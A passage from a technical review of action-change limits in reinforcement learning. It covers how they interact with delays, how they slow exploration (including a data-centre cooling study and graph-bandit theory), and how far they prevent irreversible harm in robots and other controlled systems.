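where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, 11 actions and a delay of three steps, this product is 13,310. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, explains that late observations require the same kind of augmented state as late execution and that the two delays add up. A sensor delay of two steps and a motor delay of one step therefore count as a delay of three.

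A limiter that acts before the action joins the queue adds nothing to this list, because it compares the next proposal with the most recent waiting action, which is already in the queue. It also reduces the number of possible queues. If successive settings may differ by at most two levels, only 225 of the 1,331 possible three-action queues can occur, leaving 2,250 augmented states. The number still grows exponentially with the delay, but more slowly. If the limiter acts at the machine, after the queue, the agent must also remember the last executed action.

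When observations arrive irregularly, the sequence of actions since the last observation varies in length. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) points out that a given policy follows only one of the many possible sequences after each observation, so it has the agent choose a whole sequence at once and follow it until the next observation. Under an action-change limit, every action in that sequence would have to stay within δ of the one before it.

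Derman and colleagues found another way to avoid the exponential growth. They proved that with delayed execution, the best return is achievable by a policy that looks only at the current state, provided that its rule may change over time. A fixed rule for the current state isn't enough in general. In their simplest example, the environment has two states and switches between them with probability p at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 when its action matches the current state. The best fixed rule earns a fraction

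$$\frac{1+(2p-1)^m}{2}$$

of what it could earn without a delay. For p = 0.9, that is 90 percent with a delay of one step and about 76 percent with a delay of three.

Their algorithm, Delayed-Q, predicts the state in which the new action will take effect by running the waiting actions through a learned model one by one. It then chooses an action for that state with an ordinary Q function. Before storing a step in the replay buffer, it pairs the action with the state in which the environment executed it. In 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps, Delayed-Q outperformed both a standard algorithm that ignored the delay and one that added the waiting actions to the state. It follows only one predicted path, so it works best when the environment is fairly predictable. A version without the model, which only shifted the actions in the data, gave unsatisfactory results.

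This approach could help a controller that has both a delay and a limiter, but prediction can't replace storing the previous action. The controller already has that action's exact value, and still needs it to determine which settings it may choose next and, where safety depends on how quickly the machine can change course, which states are safe.

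## How well can an agent explore in small steps?

Under an action-change limit, the time an agent takes to cross its action range depends heavily on whether it plans its path. Suppose a fan can run at 30 to 90 percent, a range of 60 points, and can change by up to 5 points every 30 seconds. An agent that goes straight from one end to the other takes 12 steps, or six minutes.

An agent that wanders takes far longer. If it draws each change uniformly between −5 and 5 points, a single change has a variance of 5²/3 ≈ 8.3, and the variances of independent changes add up. Ignoring the ends of the range, the fan's typical distance from its starting point (the standard deviation) after n steps is

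$$5\sqrt{n/3}$$

This reaches 60 points at n = 432, which takes 3.6 hours. With the ends in place, a walk that starts at one end takes about 475 steps on average to reach the other.

For a range R and a limit δ, the direct trip takes R/δ steps and the random walk takes 3(R/δ)². Tightening the limit therefore slows random exploration much more than the direct trip. With a limit of 1 point instead of 5, the direct trip takes 60 steps, or half an hour, while the random walk takes 10,800 steps, or 90 hours.

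The agent learns little from a six-minute sweep because the room takes time to respond to each speed. A better plan would hold the fan at each of 13 speeds, 5 points apart, for ten minutes. This takes 272 steps including the moves between speeds, or a little over two hours. The agent is certain to try all 13 speeds, whereas a random walk of the same length may never reach one end of the range.

The random walk does have one clear advantage over independent noise. A room that in effect averages the fan's speed over 20 steps cancels most of the independent noise but little of the random walk, which changes more slowly. After 100 steps of the walk, again ignoring the ends of the fan's range, the fan's speed has a typical spread of 29 points, and its average over the latest 20 steps has a spread of 27.

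Random walks are also convenient when many machines share a room. If all the fans sped up and slowed down together, the agent couldn't tell which one had cooled a particular rack. Giving each fan its own random walk mostly prevents this without any planning, although two slow walks can still move together for a while by chance.

### A random walk in a working data centre

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues reported using such a walk to learn how to cool a large commercial data centre. The server floor had many dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a valve that controlled the flow of chilled water. The aim was to keep the temperature and air pressure around the servers near their targets while using as little power and water as possible.

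For each fan and each valve, the exploration rule was

$$u_{t+1}=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t+v_t)\big),\qquad v_t\sim\text{Uniform}(-\delta,\delta)$$

Here u is the present setting, v is a random change, and u_min and u_max are the ends of the allowed range. Each step lasted 30 seconds. The rule limits both the range and the size of each change. Lazic and colleagues used historical data to choose a range that would keep operation safe. If no such data exist, they suggested starting with a cautious range and gradually widening it. They limited the changes because large ones may degrade the hardware over time.

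Three hours of exploration gave 360 steps. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the limits, but if δ had been a twelfth of the range, as in the fan example, 360 steps would have produced a typical spread of about 90 percent of the range.

The learning algorithm began with a model that predicted no change. It then fitted a linear model to predict each temperature and pressure from the latest five steps of measurements and settings. Two pieces of prior knowledge reduced the data it needed: each sensor depended only on nearby units, and similar parts of the floor could share coefficients.

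After exploration, a controller used the model to plan ahead. Every 30 seconds, it chose about 1,200 future settings to minimize the predicted cost, but applied only those for the next step. It kept the planned settings within the same two limits by using the tanh increment followed by a range clip, as described earlier.

Lazic and colleagues compared controllers based on three models, running each controller for about a day. The first model learned from the three-hour random walk. The second learned from a week of the existing controllers' records, which was 56 times as much data but covered only a narrow range of situations because those controllers had kept conditions so steady. The third learned from three hours in which the controller always chose the action its current model rated best, within the safe range. A controller like that can settle on a wrong model, because its choices never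 produce the data that would correct it.

The table gives the average cost of power and water in arbitrary units, and the server load as a fraction of its maximum. It covers only the times and units at which temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Chilled water entering the units | Server load | Random walk, 3 hours | Historical records, 1 week | No deliberate exploration, 3 hours |
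|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 0.7 | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 0.7 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All | All | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The random-walk controller had the lowest cost in every row. However, a reviewer in NIPS's reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) pointed out that the water was warmer on the day of the test without deliberate exploration. The table's rows allow a rough correction. If all three controllers had faced the random-walk controller's mix of conditions, their average costs would have been 110.2, 118.0 and 137.1, so the warmer water explains only about a tenth of the largest gap.

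The advantage over historical records is less certain. Before Lazic and colleagues left out the times when conditions were off target, the two averages were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6. Leaving out those times is reasonable because the controller trained on historical records was off target more often, and a controller can save money by cooling too little. But one day per controller is a small sample.

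When it controlled the temperature beside the servers directly, the random-walk model cut the average dollar cost by about 9 percent compared with the data centre's existing controllers. The comparison used one day of data from the new controller and one week from the old ones.

None of these comparisons shows what the action-change limit contributed, because Lazic and colleagues kept it during both the random walk and later control. To isolate its effect, they would have needed another three hours in which the fans and valves could change by any amount within the same safe range. They also didn't measure wear, so their reason for the limit remains an engineering judgement.

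The reviewer also asked whether the limit on step size was the only safety measure during exploration, or whether anyone was monitoring temperatures at critical points. The published description of the exploration phase includes the range limit and the limit on changes, but no temperature at which exploration would stop. If those were the only safeguards, the range limit protected the servers from prolonged overheating. Without it, a fan's speed could have drifted down to zero in small steps within the three hours.

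Jeen, Abate and Cullen (2022), in *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, kept this scheme's short initial learning period but replaced the random walk with planned exploration. Their system, PEARL, trains several neural networks to predict how the building will respond. During the learning period, it picks the sequence of actions for which the predicted rewards vary most, because it should learn most from those actions. The algorithm as printed doesn't limit how much the action can change between steps.

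Jeen and colleagues tested PEARL only on simulated buildings. A mixed-use building in Athens emitted 46.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year under PEARL, compared with 68.1 tonnes under a conventional rule-based controller. PEARL outperformed the other learning algorithms in all three buildings, but it outperformed the rule-based controller in only one. Jeen's doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, also implements random-walk exploration.

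### Bandits on a graph

Mathematicians study how much an agent loses by moving in small steps with a simplified model, the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, named after a row of slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the ordinary version, it can choose any option at any time. Zhang, Johansson and Li (2022), in *Multi-armed Bandit Learning on a Graph*, placed the options on the nodes of a graph and allowed the agent only to stay where it is or move to a neighbouring node.

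If a fan has 13 speeds spaced 5 points apart and can change by at most 5 points per step, its speeds form a graph of 13 nodes in a line. The graph's diameter D, the number of steps between its two most distant nodes, is 12.

Zhang and colleagues measured performance by regret, the reward that the agent loses compared with spending every step at the best node:

$$\text{Regret}=\mathbb E\left[T\mu^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]$$

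T is the number of steps, μ* is the best node's average reward, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

Their algorithm, G-UCB, starts by visiting every node at least once. It then gives each node an optimistic score:

$$\text{average reward so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}}$$

where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of visits to that node. A node with few visits gets a large bonus, so the agent will go back and check it. The algorithm finds the route to the highest-scoring node that sacrifices the least reward, judged by the same scores. When the agent arrives, it stays until the number of visits to that node has doubled. Then the algorithm recalculates the scores and chooses the next destination.

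Zhang and colleagues proved that, after the opening tour, the regret is at most a constant multiple of

$$\sqrt{|S|\,T\log T}+D\,|S|\log T$$

where |S| is the number of nodes. The square root is the cost of learning which node is best. Apart from the logarithm, it matches the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the ordinary bandit problem, where the agent can jump anywhere.

The term with D accounts for the reward lost to travel. Each change of destination loses at most about D, because the direct route takes at most D steps and each step loses at most 1. Under the doubling rule, a node's visit count doubles each time it serves as the destination. Each node can therefore be the destination only about log₂ T times, and the total number of trips grows as |S| log T.

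Travel therefore matters less over time. The reward lost to learning exceeds the reward lost to travel once T exceeds D²|S| log T, which for the fan is about 18,400 steps, or a little over six days. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so this figure is only an order of magnitude. A tight limit mainly slows the agent at the start. For a fixed set of 61 speeds, one point apart, tightening the limit from 5 points to 1 raises D from 12 to 60 and multiplies the reward lost to travel by five, but does not change the reward lost to learning.

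This result depends on several assumptions that don't hold in a server room. The agent knows the graph in advance, its moves always succeed, and it can undo any move because the graph is undirected. The reward also depends only on the current node. In the room, however, a fan speed that worked at noon may be too low at three, and the temperature depends on earlier speeds as well as the current one.

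The opening tour is also a safety problem. The agent must try every node, including a standstill if the graph contains one, before the guarantee applies. The regret bound doesn't count the rewards lost during the tour.

### When the permitted moves change

The permitted changes may also vary with conditions, for example if an operator tightens the limit while the servers are busy. *Learning from Local Walks on Dynamic Graphs with Bandit Feedback* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, July 2026) extends the theory to graphs whose connections change from step to step. The agent sees only the connections at its current node, so it may know which node is best but have no way to get there.

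Connecting every pair of nodes at least once isn't enough for an agent to explore well. In one counterexample, the best node stays cut off until the final step, when the graph becomes fully connected, so an agent that starts elsewhere loses reward on every step but the last. Another counterexample shows that even a large share of well-connected periods doesn't help if they all come at the end.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead set conditions on a simple random walk, in which the agent either stays put or moves to one of its current neighbours, all with equal probability. In every window of W steps, the graph must be well connected for at least a fraction ρ of the steps, meaning that its spectral gap is at least γ. The spectral gap is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the influence of the walk's starting point fades faster. The walk must also have the same long-run visiting frequencies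 at every step, which is the case if each node keeps the same number of neighbours.

Their algorithms explore with this random walk, choose the node that looks best, and then go to it. If the node is out of reach, the agent keeps walking at random until it can step there. When all n nodes have the same number of neighbours, the expected regret is at most a constant multiple of

$$\Gamma\,n\left(\frac{\log(nT)}{\Delta^2}+1\right),\qquad \Gamma=W+\frac{\log n}{\rho\gamma}$$

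where Δ is the gap between the best average reward and the second best. The fraction gives the cost of identifying the best node, and the 1 gives the cost of reaching it afterwards, which doesn't grow with T. Average regret per step therefore shrinks to zero.

The quantity Γ also shows that random exploration takes many steps under a tight limit. For the fan's unchanging line of 13 speeds, γ is about 0.02 and log n/γ is about 120 steps. With a limit of 1 point and 61 speeds, γ falls to about 0.0009 and log n/γ rises to about 4,600 steps. A line's spectral gap shrinks with the square of its length, for the same reason that the fan's random spread took 3(R/δ)² steps.

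An agent can explore in fewer steps by favouring promising neighbours. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a version that moves more often towards nodes with high optimistic scores but keeps some of the plain random walk so that it can't stay trapped. In a simulation with 205 nodes and several close competitors, it stopped exploring after a median of 1,850 steps, compared with 6,000 for the plain walk. They ran only five random seeds. It's also unclear whether the simulation satisfied their condition. They describe changes that preserve each node's number of neighbours, but also separate probabilities of connections appearing and disappearing, which normally wouldn't preserve it.

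The version that favours promising nodes has a weaker worst-case guarantee than the plain walk. It provably learns faster only if this preference sends it more often to the nodes that are hardest to tell apart.

### Poor actions in between

An agent may never reach a better action if it has to pass through worse ones first. In the earlier example of the rattling fan, the agent earns 1 per step at full speed, 0.9 when the fan is off, and nothing at the speeds in between. With a limit of 0.2, the fan rattles for four steps on the way from off to full speed.

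The agent loses 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units of reward while crossing and then gains 0.1 per step, so it recovers this loss after 40 steps in total. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent has at least Dμ*/Δ steps left, at least one optimal plan ends at the best node, whatever lies in between. For this fan, the formula gives 5 × 1/0.1 = 50 steps, slightly more than necessary because it allows for the worst arrangement of rewards.

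An agent that discounts future rewards may therefore stay put even if it knows all the rewards. The crossing is worth making only if γ⁴ exceeds 0.9, where γ is now the discount factor, so γ must be above 0.974. At 0.95, the agent maximizes its discounted return by leaving the fan off. A designer who tightens the limit may also have to raise the discount factor.

An agent that doesn't know the rewards has a harder problem. Suppose it moves down, holds or moves up at random on a tenth of its steps, and otherwise makes the choice it rates highest, which at every rattling speed is to move down. To get from off to full speed, it must climb five levels through random moves, even though most of its steps at the rattling speeds take it back down. At one step every 30 seconds, this would take about 19 years on average. Without the limit, an agent that picked one of the six speeds at random on a tenth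 of its steps would try full speed about every half hour.

Noise that persists for several steps can solve this by carrying the fan through the rattling speeds in one sweep, while larger noise can't because the limiter caps every step. This is a better argument for correlated exploration than the simulation results described earlier.

Optimistic planning solves the problem more reliably. G-UCB chooses a distant destination and heads there even if it incurs losses on the way. Zhang and colleagues compared it with learners that always move to the adjacent node with the best score. On a ten-by-ten grid, over 20,000 steps and 100 simulations, these local learners had clearly higher regret than G-UCB, even though one used the same kind of optimistic score. The bonus for rarely visited nodes helps little if the agent considers only the next step.

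### Policies that need fast changes

Some losses remain however well the agent explores, because the limit prevents it from following the best policy. Suppose the servers switch between two jobs every four steps. One job needs the fan at 80 percent and the other at 40 percent, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the actual and required speeds.

Without a limit, the fan can match every switch exactly. With a limit of 5 points, it can move only 20 points while a job lasts. An agent that begins to move when the job changes is off by 17.5 points on average. An agent that knows the schedule can start earlier and reduce this to 15 points, the best possible under the limit. A fan that stayed at 60 percent would be off by 20. The limit therefore removes three-quarters of the benefit of changing speed, and only a limit of 40 points or more would restore all of it.

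Regret in the graph bandit doesn't include this kind of loss, because it compares the agent with one that stays at the best node forever and never needs to make a fast change. The theory therefore applies best to tasks where the agent has to find one good setting, and much less to balancing, catching or running, where the action must keep changing.

Benchmark results combine this loss with the loss from harder exploration. In the DD-SRad experiments described earlier, tight limits lowered the return on HalfCheetah by 28 to 35 percent, but those runs can't separate the two effects. An experimenter could separate them by taking the best policy trained under wide limits, imposing the tight limits on it, and continuing training. If the resulting policy earned a higher return than one trained under tight limits from the start, harder exploration would explain at least that difference.

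### A limit that seemed to help learning

A study of insurance suggests that a limit can make learning steadier without constraining the final policy much. Avanzi, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, trained an agent to estimate how much an insurer still has to pay on each open claim. As new information arrives, the agent revises its previous estimate:

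$$\text{new estimate}=\text{old estimate}\times e^{a},\qquad -\ln K\le a\le \ln K$$

The estimate can therefore rise or fall by at most a factor of K per period. This is a range limit on the revision, a, and an action-change limit on the logarithm of the estimate. The previous estimate is part of the state, so the agent can observe where each revision starts.

Avanzi and colleagues introduced the bound to stop exploration from driving the estimates to extremes. Random revisions accumulate as in a random walk, except that they multiply instead of adding up. If the agent drew its action a uniformly from the allowed range for 20 periods, the estimate would typically drift by a factor of about 6 with K = 2, and by a factor of about 380 with K = 10.

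Avanzi and colleagues found that K = 2 often gave better results than larger values, although it's quite restrictive. They suggest that a larger range of actions is less stable, and that the agent may not have enough data to learn how to use it. After training, with exploration turned off, most revisions were close to zero and the bound seldom took effect. Large revisions occurred mostly in the early periods of a claim, when the estimate is most uncertain. They conclude that the bound mainly steadied learning and did little to distort the final policy.

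The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the reward also encouraged small revisions. In periods without a payment, it included a penalty proportional to

$$\left(\frac{|a|}{\ln K}\right)^2$$

A policy trained with this penalty would make mostly small revisions even without a bound. The penalty also depends on K. Doubling an estimate incurs the full penalty when K = 2 but only a quarter of it when K = 4, since ln 2 is half of ln 4. A smaller K therefore both tightens the bound and strengthens the penalty, and either may have produced the better results.

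The data were also synthetic, and the agent's estimates had no effect on the claims themselves, so a bad revision during exploration could not cause any damage. The results are therefore evidence about how a limit affects learning, but not about whether it prevents harm.

Even here, the limit made large errors in the starting estimate slow to correct. Avanzi and colleagues give the example of a claim worth $1,000 that starts with an estimate of $1 million. With K = 2, the agent can at most halve the estimate each period, so it needs ten periods to reach about $1,000, or two and a half years if it revises quarterly. Many claims would settle before then, so the researchers put considerable effort into choosing good starting estimates.

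## Does the limit bound the harm from irreversible actions?

An action-change limit bounds how much irreversible harm one step can add, provided that harm varies smoothly with the action and the state stays the same. A series of small changes to the action can still do any amount of damage, and so can repeating the same action. When the limit prevents irreversible harm, it does so mostly by giving the agent time to respond to a warning.

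### The best case for the limit

Suppose a robot polishes a coated metal panel, and its action is the force with which it presses. The robot can't put back any coating it has removed. Let H(s, a) be the irreversible harm from one step with action a in state s, which here is the depth of coating removed. Harm varies smoothly with the action if some constant L satisfies

$$|H(s,a)-H(s,a')|\le L\,|a-a'|$$

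for every state and every pair of actions. L is a Lipschitz constant, like the one for smooth policies earlier. It gives the fastest rate at which harm can rise with the action. Under an action-change limit, it follows that

$$H(s,a_t)\le H(s,a_{t-1})+L\delta$$

If one extra newton removes at most 2 micrometres more per step, and δ is 0.5 newtons, then each step can remove at most 1 micrometre more than repeating the previous action would. The designer can make this bound as small as necessary by reducing δ. Without the limit, a policy that suddenly pressed 20 newtons harder could remove an extra 40 micrometres in one step.

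*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which studies bandit problems where errors may be irreparable, makes a similar smoothness assumption, that rewards decrease at a bounded rate. But it also assumes that the agent always has a safe fallback action. Under an action-change limit, the nearest thing to a fallback is repeating the previous action, which may no longer be safe.

The bound also covers only one step. After n steps the force can be nδ higher than at the start, and step n can do nLδ more harm than the starting force would. If the starting force removes nothing, the total harm is at most

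$$L\delta\,(1+2+\dots+n)=L\delta\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

For the polishing robot, that is 210 micrometres after 20 steps. Because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, a limit ten times tighter allows the same damage in only about three times as many steps. With a limit of 0.05 newtons, the robot could still remove 210 micrometres in 65 steps.

The state changes as well. The change in harm from one step to the next is

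$$\big[H(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-H(s_{t+1},a_t)\big]+\big[H(s_{t+1},a_t)-H(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The left-hand bracket is the effect of changing the action, which can't exceed Lδ. The right-hand bracket is the effect of the new state with the action unchanged, and δ doesn't appear in it. For example, when the robot wears through the coating, the force that was harmless a moment ago scratches the metal underneath.

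### A tank, a glass plate and a deleted record

A 100-litre tank holds 60 litres of solvent and gains 2 litres at every step because its inlet valve is open slightly too far. If the controller keeps the valve at this setting, the tank is full after 20 steps and starts to overflow into the soil. The action never changes, so the controller satisfies every action-change limit, even δ = 0. The harm is also smooth, with L = 1, because at any given level, letting in one more litre spills at most one more litre. The inequality from the best case therefore holds at every step, but it doesn't prevent the overflow.

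Suppose a press squeezes a glass plate that cracks at a threshold of 50 newtons. The press starts at zero and adds 4 newtons per step. After 12 steps the force is 48 newtons and the plate is intact. The next step is the same size as the others, but it raises the force to 52 newtons and breaks the plate.

If the plate breaks at exactly 50 newtons, no Lipschitz constant exists, because the harm jumps from nothing to a whole plate. If the damage instead builds up steadily over, say, the last tenth of a newton, L is 10 plates per newton, and a step of 4 newtons can add at most 40 plates' worth of harm. This bound is uninformative because the press holds only one plate.

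Thresholds can also lie in the state. Moldovan and Abbeel built a grid world in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring square. It can drop any number of levels but climb only one. A drop of two or more levels takes one ordinary move, like a step on flat ground, but the agent can get back up only by a detour, if one exists. Because the heights are random, such drops make up 24 percent of the possible moves between neighbouring squares. In their experiments, an explorer drawn to unseen squares got trapped.

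Some choices have no small version, such as whether a program keeps or deletes the only copy of a record. If the designer codes keeping as 0 and deleting as 1, an action-change limit below 1 permanently prevents deletion, and a limit of 1 or more has no effect.

The designer might let the policy output a score between 0 and 1 and delete the record when the score exceeds 0.5. With δ = 0.1 and a starting score of 0, the limit delays the earliest possible deletion from the first step to the sixth, but the deletion is just as complete. Treating the score as a probability of deletion doesn't help much. If the probability rises by 0.1 per step from zero, the chance that the record survives five steps is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 15 percent.

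### When a warning comes in time

The glass plate might creak before it cracks. If the agent can detect the creak and stop, an action-change limit can save the plate, because it makes the agent pass through the range of forces at which the plate creaks. Without the limit, the press could go in one step from 30 newtons, where the plate is silent, to 60 newtons, where it cracks.

Let harm begin when the action reaches a level A, and let a warning appear whenever the action is above a lower level W. Each reading arrives k steps late. The last action without a warning is at most W, so the first action that triggers one is at most W + δ. The agent doesn't know about the warning yet, and it may raise the action by δ at each of the next k steps. When the reading arrives, the action is therefore at most W + (k + 1)δ. If the agent then stops raising it, no harm occurs as long as

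$$W+(k+1)\,\delta<A$$

With W = 0.7, A = 1 and k = 3, a limit of 0.05 is safe and a limit of 0.1 is not:

| Moment | Action with δ = 0.05 | Action with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last action without a warning | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| First action above W | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| One step later | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two steps later | 0.85 | 1.00, harm begins |
| Three steps later, just as the reading arrives | 0.90 | 1.10 |

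Safe values of δ are those below (A − W)/(k + 1), which is 0.075 here. This bound would be 0.3 if the reading arrived without delay and 0.03 if it arrived nine steps late.

Deciding more often barely relaxes the requirement, because the requirement depends on the delay in seconds. Suppose steps last 30 seconds and the delay is three steps, or 90 seconds. The action can then rise by almost 0.15 per minute. If the designer shortens the steps to one second, the same delay is 90 steps, δ must be below 0.0033, and the action can rise by almost 0.2 per minute. Ibarz and colleagues write that the delay between a measurement and the resulting action on real robots is usually between milliseconds and seconds.

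The designer has to know A to set a range limit, but only needs to know the distance between W and A to use the warning. The agent discovers where they lie by approaching slowly. For example, an inspector who tests many plates of unknown strength can use the same δ for all of them if each creaks at least 10 newtons before it cracks.

But the condition assumes, among other things, that harm depends only on the present action, so that the agent is safe as soon as it stops increasing that action. This is false for the polishing robot, which keeps removing coating while it holds the force steady. It is also false for the tank. An alarm at 90 litres gives the controller five steps' notice, but the tank still overflows if the controller leaves the valve where it is. The controller has to close the valve in time, and the action-change limit makes it close the valve more slowly.

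The warning must also be reliable. With δ = 0.05 in the example, the agent can miss one reading and still stop at 0.95, but if it misses two in a row, the action reaches 1. A sensor that misses 5 percent of warnings independently would miss the first two about once in 400 approaches. Real sensor failures are rarely independent, however, and a stuck sensor misses every warning.

Finally, the agent must respond to the warning. A policy that has never experienced a cracked plate will not have learned to respond to a creak, and its exploration noise may increase the force anyway. The designer can solve this by putting the response outside the policy, for example with a limiter that blocks any increase in force while the warning lasts. Ibarz and colleagues describe robot arms that stop moving when a force sensor at the wrist detects an impact. They treat smooth actions and the recognition of unsafe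 situations as separate safety measures. Once an unsafe situation is recognized, a recovery policy can take over or the robot can shut down.

### Four kinds of harm

Whether the limit helps depends on what causes the damage.

| Kind of harm | Example | What an action-change limit does |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt movement | A sudden reversal strips a gear | Bounds the size of each jolt |
| Action level | A press cracks a glass plate | Delays the harm, and prevents it if the warning condition holds |
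| Accumulation over time | A tank overflows | Sets no useful bound, and can slow the correction |
| Single discrete choice | A program deletes the only copy of a record | Forbids the choice entirely or has no effect |

Abrupt movement is the kind of harm the limit suits best. If the action is a velocity and steps last T seconds, a machine part of mass m needs a force of at most

$$F=\frac{m\,\delta}{T}$$

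to follow the commands, assuming that it changes speed evenly over the step. A 2-kilogram arm with δ = 0.1 metres per second and steps of 0.02 seconds needs at most 10 newtons. Without the limit, a reversal from 1 metre per second forwards to 1 metre per second backwards would take 200. The protection depends on what the action is, however. If the agent controls the force directly, the limit only makes the force build up gradually, and the designer needs a range limit to cap it.

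When roboticists smooth actions, they usually do so to prevent this damage, and *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) filters fast variations out of its planner's noise for the same reason. *FAR* (2026) tests a method for robots that retry failed tasks. It reports that smoothed perturbations, its preferred choice for real robots, performed about as well as pure Gaussian noise in those tests.

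A jolt can also damage the object a robot is handling. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), a robot lifted a cube using a policy trained in simulation. Passing its actions through an exponential moving average, the first-order filter described earlier, made it drop the cube less often, particularly later in each attempt. It still sometimes dropped the cube, partly because unstable grasps let it slip. A dropped cube can be picked up again, but breaking a wine glass would have been irreversible, and the filter would have prevented only some of the breakages.

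When harm depends on the action level and the designer knows which levels are dangerous, a range limit protects more directly than a limit on action changes. The action-change limit is useful mainly when the designer doesn't know which levels are dangerous but can count on a warning before the action reaches them.

Harm that accumulates is harder to bound, because smoother exploration can make it worse. Suppose the tank holds 60 litres, but its inflow and outflow now balance on average. Exploration adds noise to the net inflow, with a standard deviation of 2 litres per step. If the noise is independent, its effects mostly cancel, and after 100 steps the level has a standard deviation of 20 litres. If each noise value instead has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the valve moves more gently, but the standard deviation of the level rises to 83 litres. Ignoring what happens when the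 tank is empty or full along the way, the chance of a spill, meaning a level above 100 litres at step 100, rises from 2 percent to 31 percent.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) similarly warns that exploration strategies that follow a coherent plan over long periods could do more harm than random actions, because a consistently bad policy may be more insidious. Correlated noise helps learning because it carries the system to new states, but this also makes it dangerous when some of those states are impossible to leave. López and Cruz recommend red noise for robots because it was statistically tied with the best strategies in learning efficiency and final performance and gave the smoothest exploration. Those three measures would not show whether a robot had moved smoothly into a situation it couldn't get out of.

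Even a rule that checks each state and action separately can miss harm that accumulates. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same action there. Whether the agent ends up trapped depends on what it does afterwards and how often. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that only whole policies can be called safe, not single states or actions. The damage to the tendon-driven robot described earlier is another example of this kind of harm.

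The useful safeguards for a single discrete choice, such as a deletion, do not depend on the size of the previous action. A backup makes the deletion reversible, and requiring a person to approve each deletion catches mistakes before they happen.

### Experiments that count failures

No published experiment appears to have compared irreversible failures during training with and without a limit on action changes. Several experiments have counted falls, crashes or rollovers, and they show how smoothing, limits on the size of actions and the amount of noise affect these failures. But someone then sets the robot upright and training continues, so these failures are only a stand-in for irreversible harm.

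The closest comparison is *Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025), which taught a 12-kilogram four-legged robot to walk in about eight minutes. The policy chose a target angle for each of the 12 joints, within a fixed distance of a standing pose, and a filter smoothed the targets before the motors followed them. Because these targets were bounded, an ordinary low-pass filter would also have capped the change per step, as shown earlier. The researchers preferred a "One-Euro" filter, which smooths slow movements but lets fast ones through, because a low-pass filter made the robot less agile.

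Both filters were compared with no filter in simulation, with ten training runs per setting. The low-pass filter led to few falls, while training without a filter gave high performance. This suggests that smoothing can prevent falls with some loss of speed. Without a filter, early policies reportedly made uncoordinated, jittery movements, which made the robot's estimate of its own velocity inaccurate. Some of the benefit of filtering may therefore have come from better velocity estimates rather than gentler movement.

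Two other results from the same study link smoother movement to fewer falls, but smoothness may not be the cause. Among the learning algorithms that Bohlinger and colleagues tested, CrossQ had the fewest falls and the smallest changes in action. But the algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers suspect that CrossQ estimates values more accurately. They also tried a pattern generator that produces a steady trot, which the policy only adjusts. The robot never fell during training with the generator, but fell several times without it. The generator makes the feet move smoothly, but it also starts the robot off with a stable gait, and it halved the top speed, from 1.5 to about 0.75 metres per second.

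Smoothing wasn't enough on another four-legged robot. Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, used a low-pass filter and interpolated between successive actions. Their method, APRL, also penalizes joint targets far from a normal standing pose. The permitted distance grows as training proceeds and shrinks by a tenth when the robot's movements differ too much from what a learned model predicts. When the researchers tried to train the real robot without this penalty, its actions were too aggressive for them to collect even a small amount of data. They describe filtering and interpolation as part of the general setup, so both were presumably in use during that attempt.

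In simulation, over five training runs, APRL led to significantly fewer falls than unrestricted training and reached a similar final speed. Replacing the penalty with a hard clip at the same distance led to more falls. Smith and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but clipping removes the gradient, as explained earlier, so the policy may have learned more slowly to stay within bounds. A limit that holds at every step can produce more failures than a soft one if it makes the agent learn badly. Smith and colleagues add that APRL isn't a proper safety mechanism, because it doesn't aim to prevent every failure.

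*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) gives more precise evidence for limiting the action level. Its agent learned to drive a car fast over rough ground. The agent started with a low maximum speed, and the algorithm raised the maximum only while a set of critics all rated slightly higher speeds as safe. Below that maximum, the speed command could change by any amount. The table shows the average number of failures in 250,000 steps of simulated training, with the standard deviation over five runs. A failure is a rollover for the car and a loss of upright posture for the running robot.

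| Method | Car, flat ground | Car, bumpy ground | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft actor-critic | 287 ± 35 | 363 ± 56 | 152 ± 31 |
| RACER without the growing speed limit | 108 ± 9 | 152 ± 35 | 26 ± 6 |
| RACER | 69 ± 4 | 100 ± 9 | 11 ± 12 |

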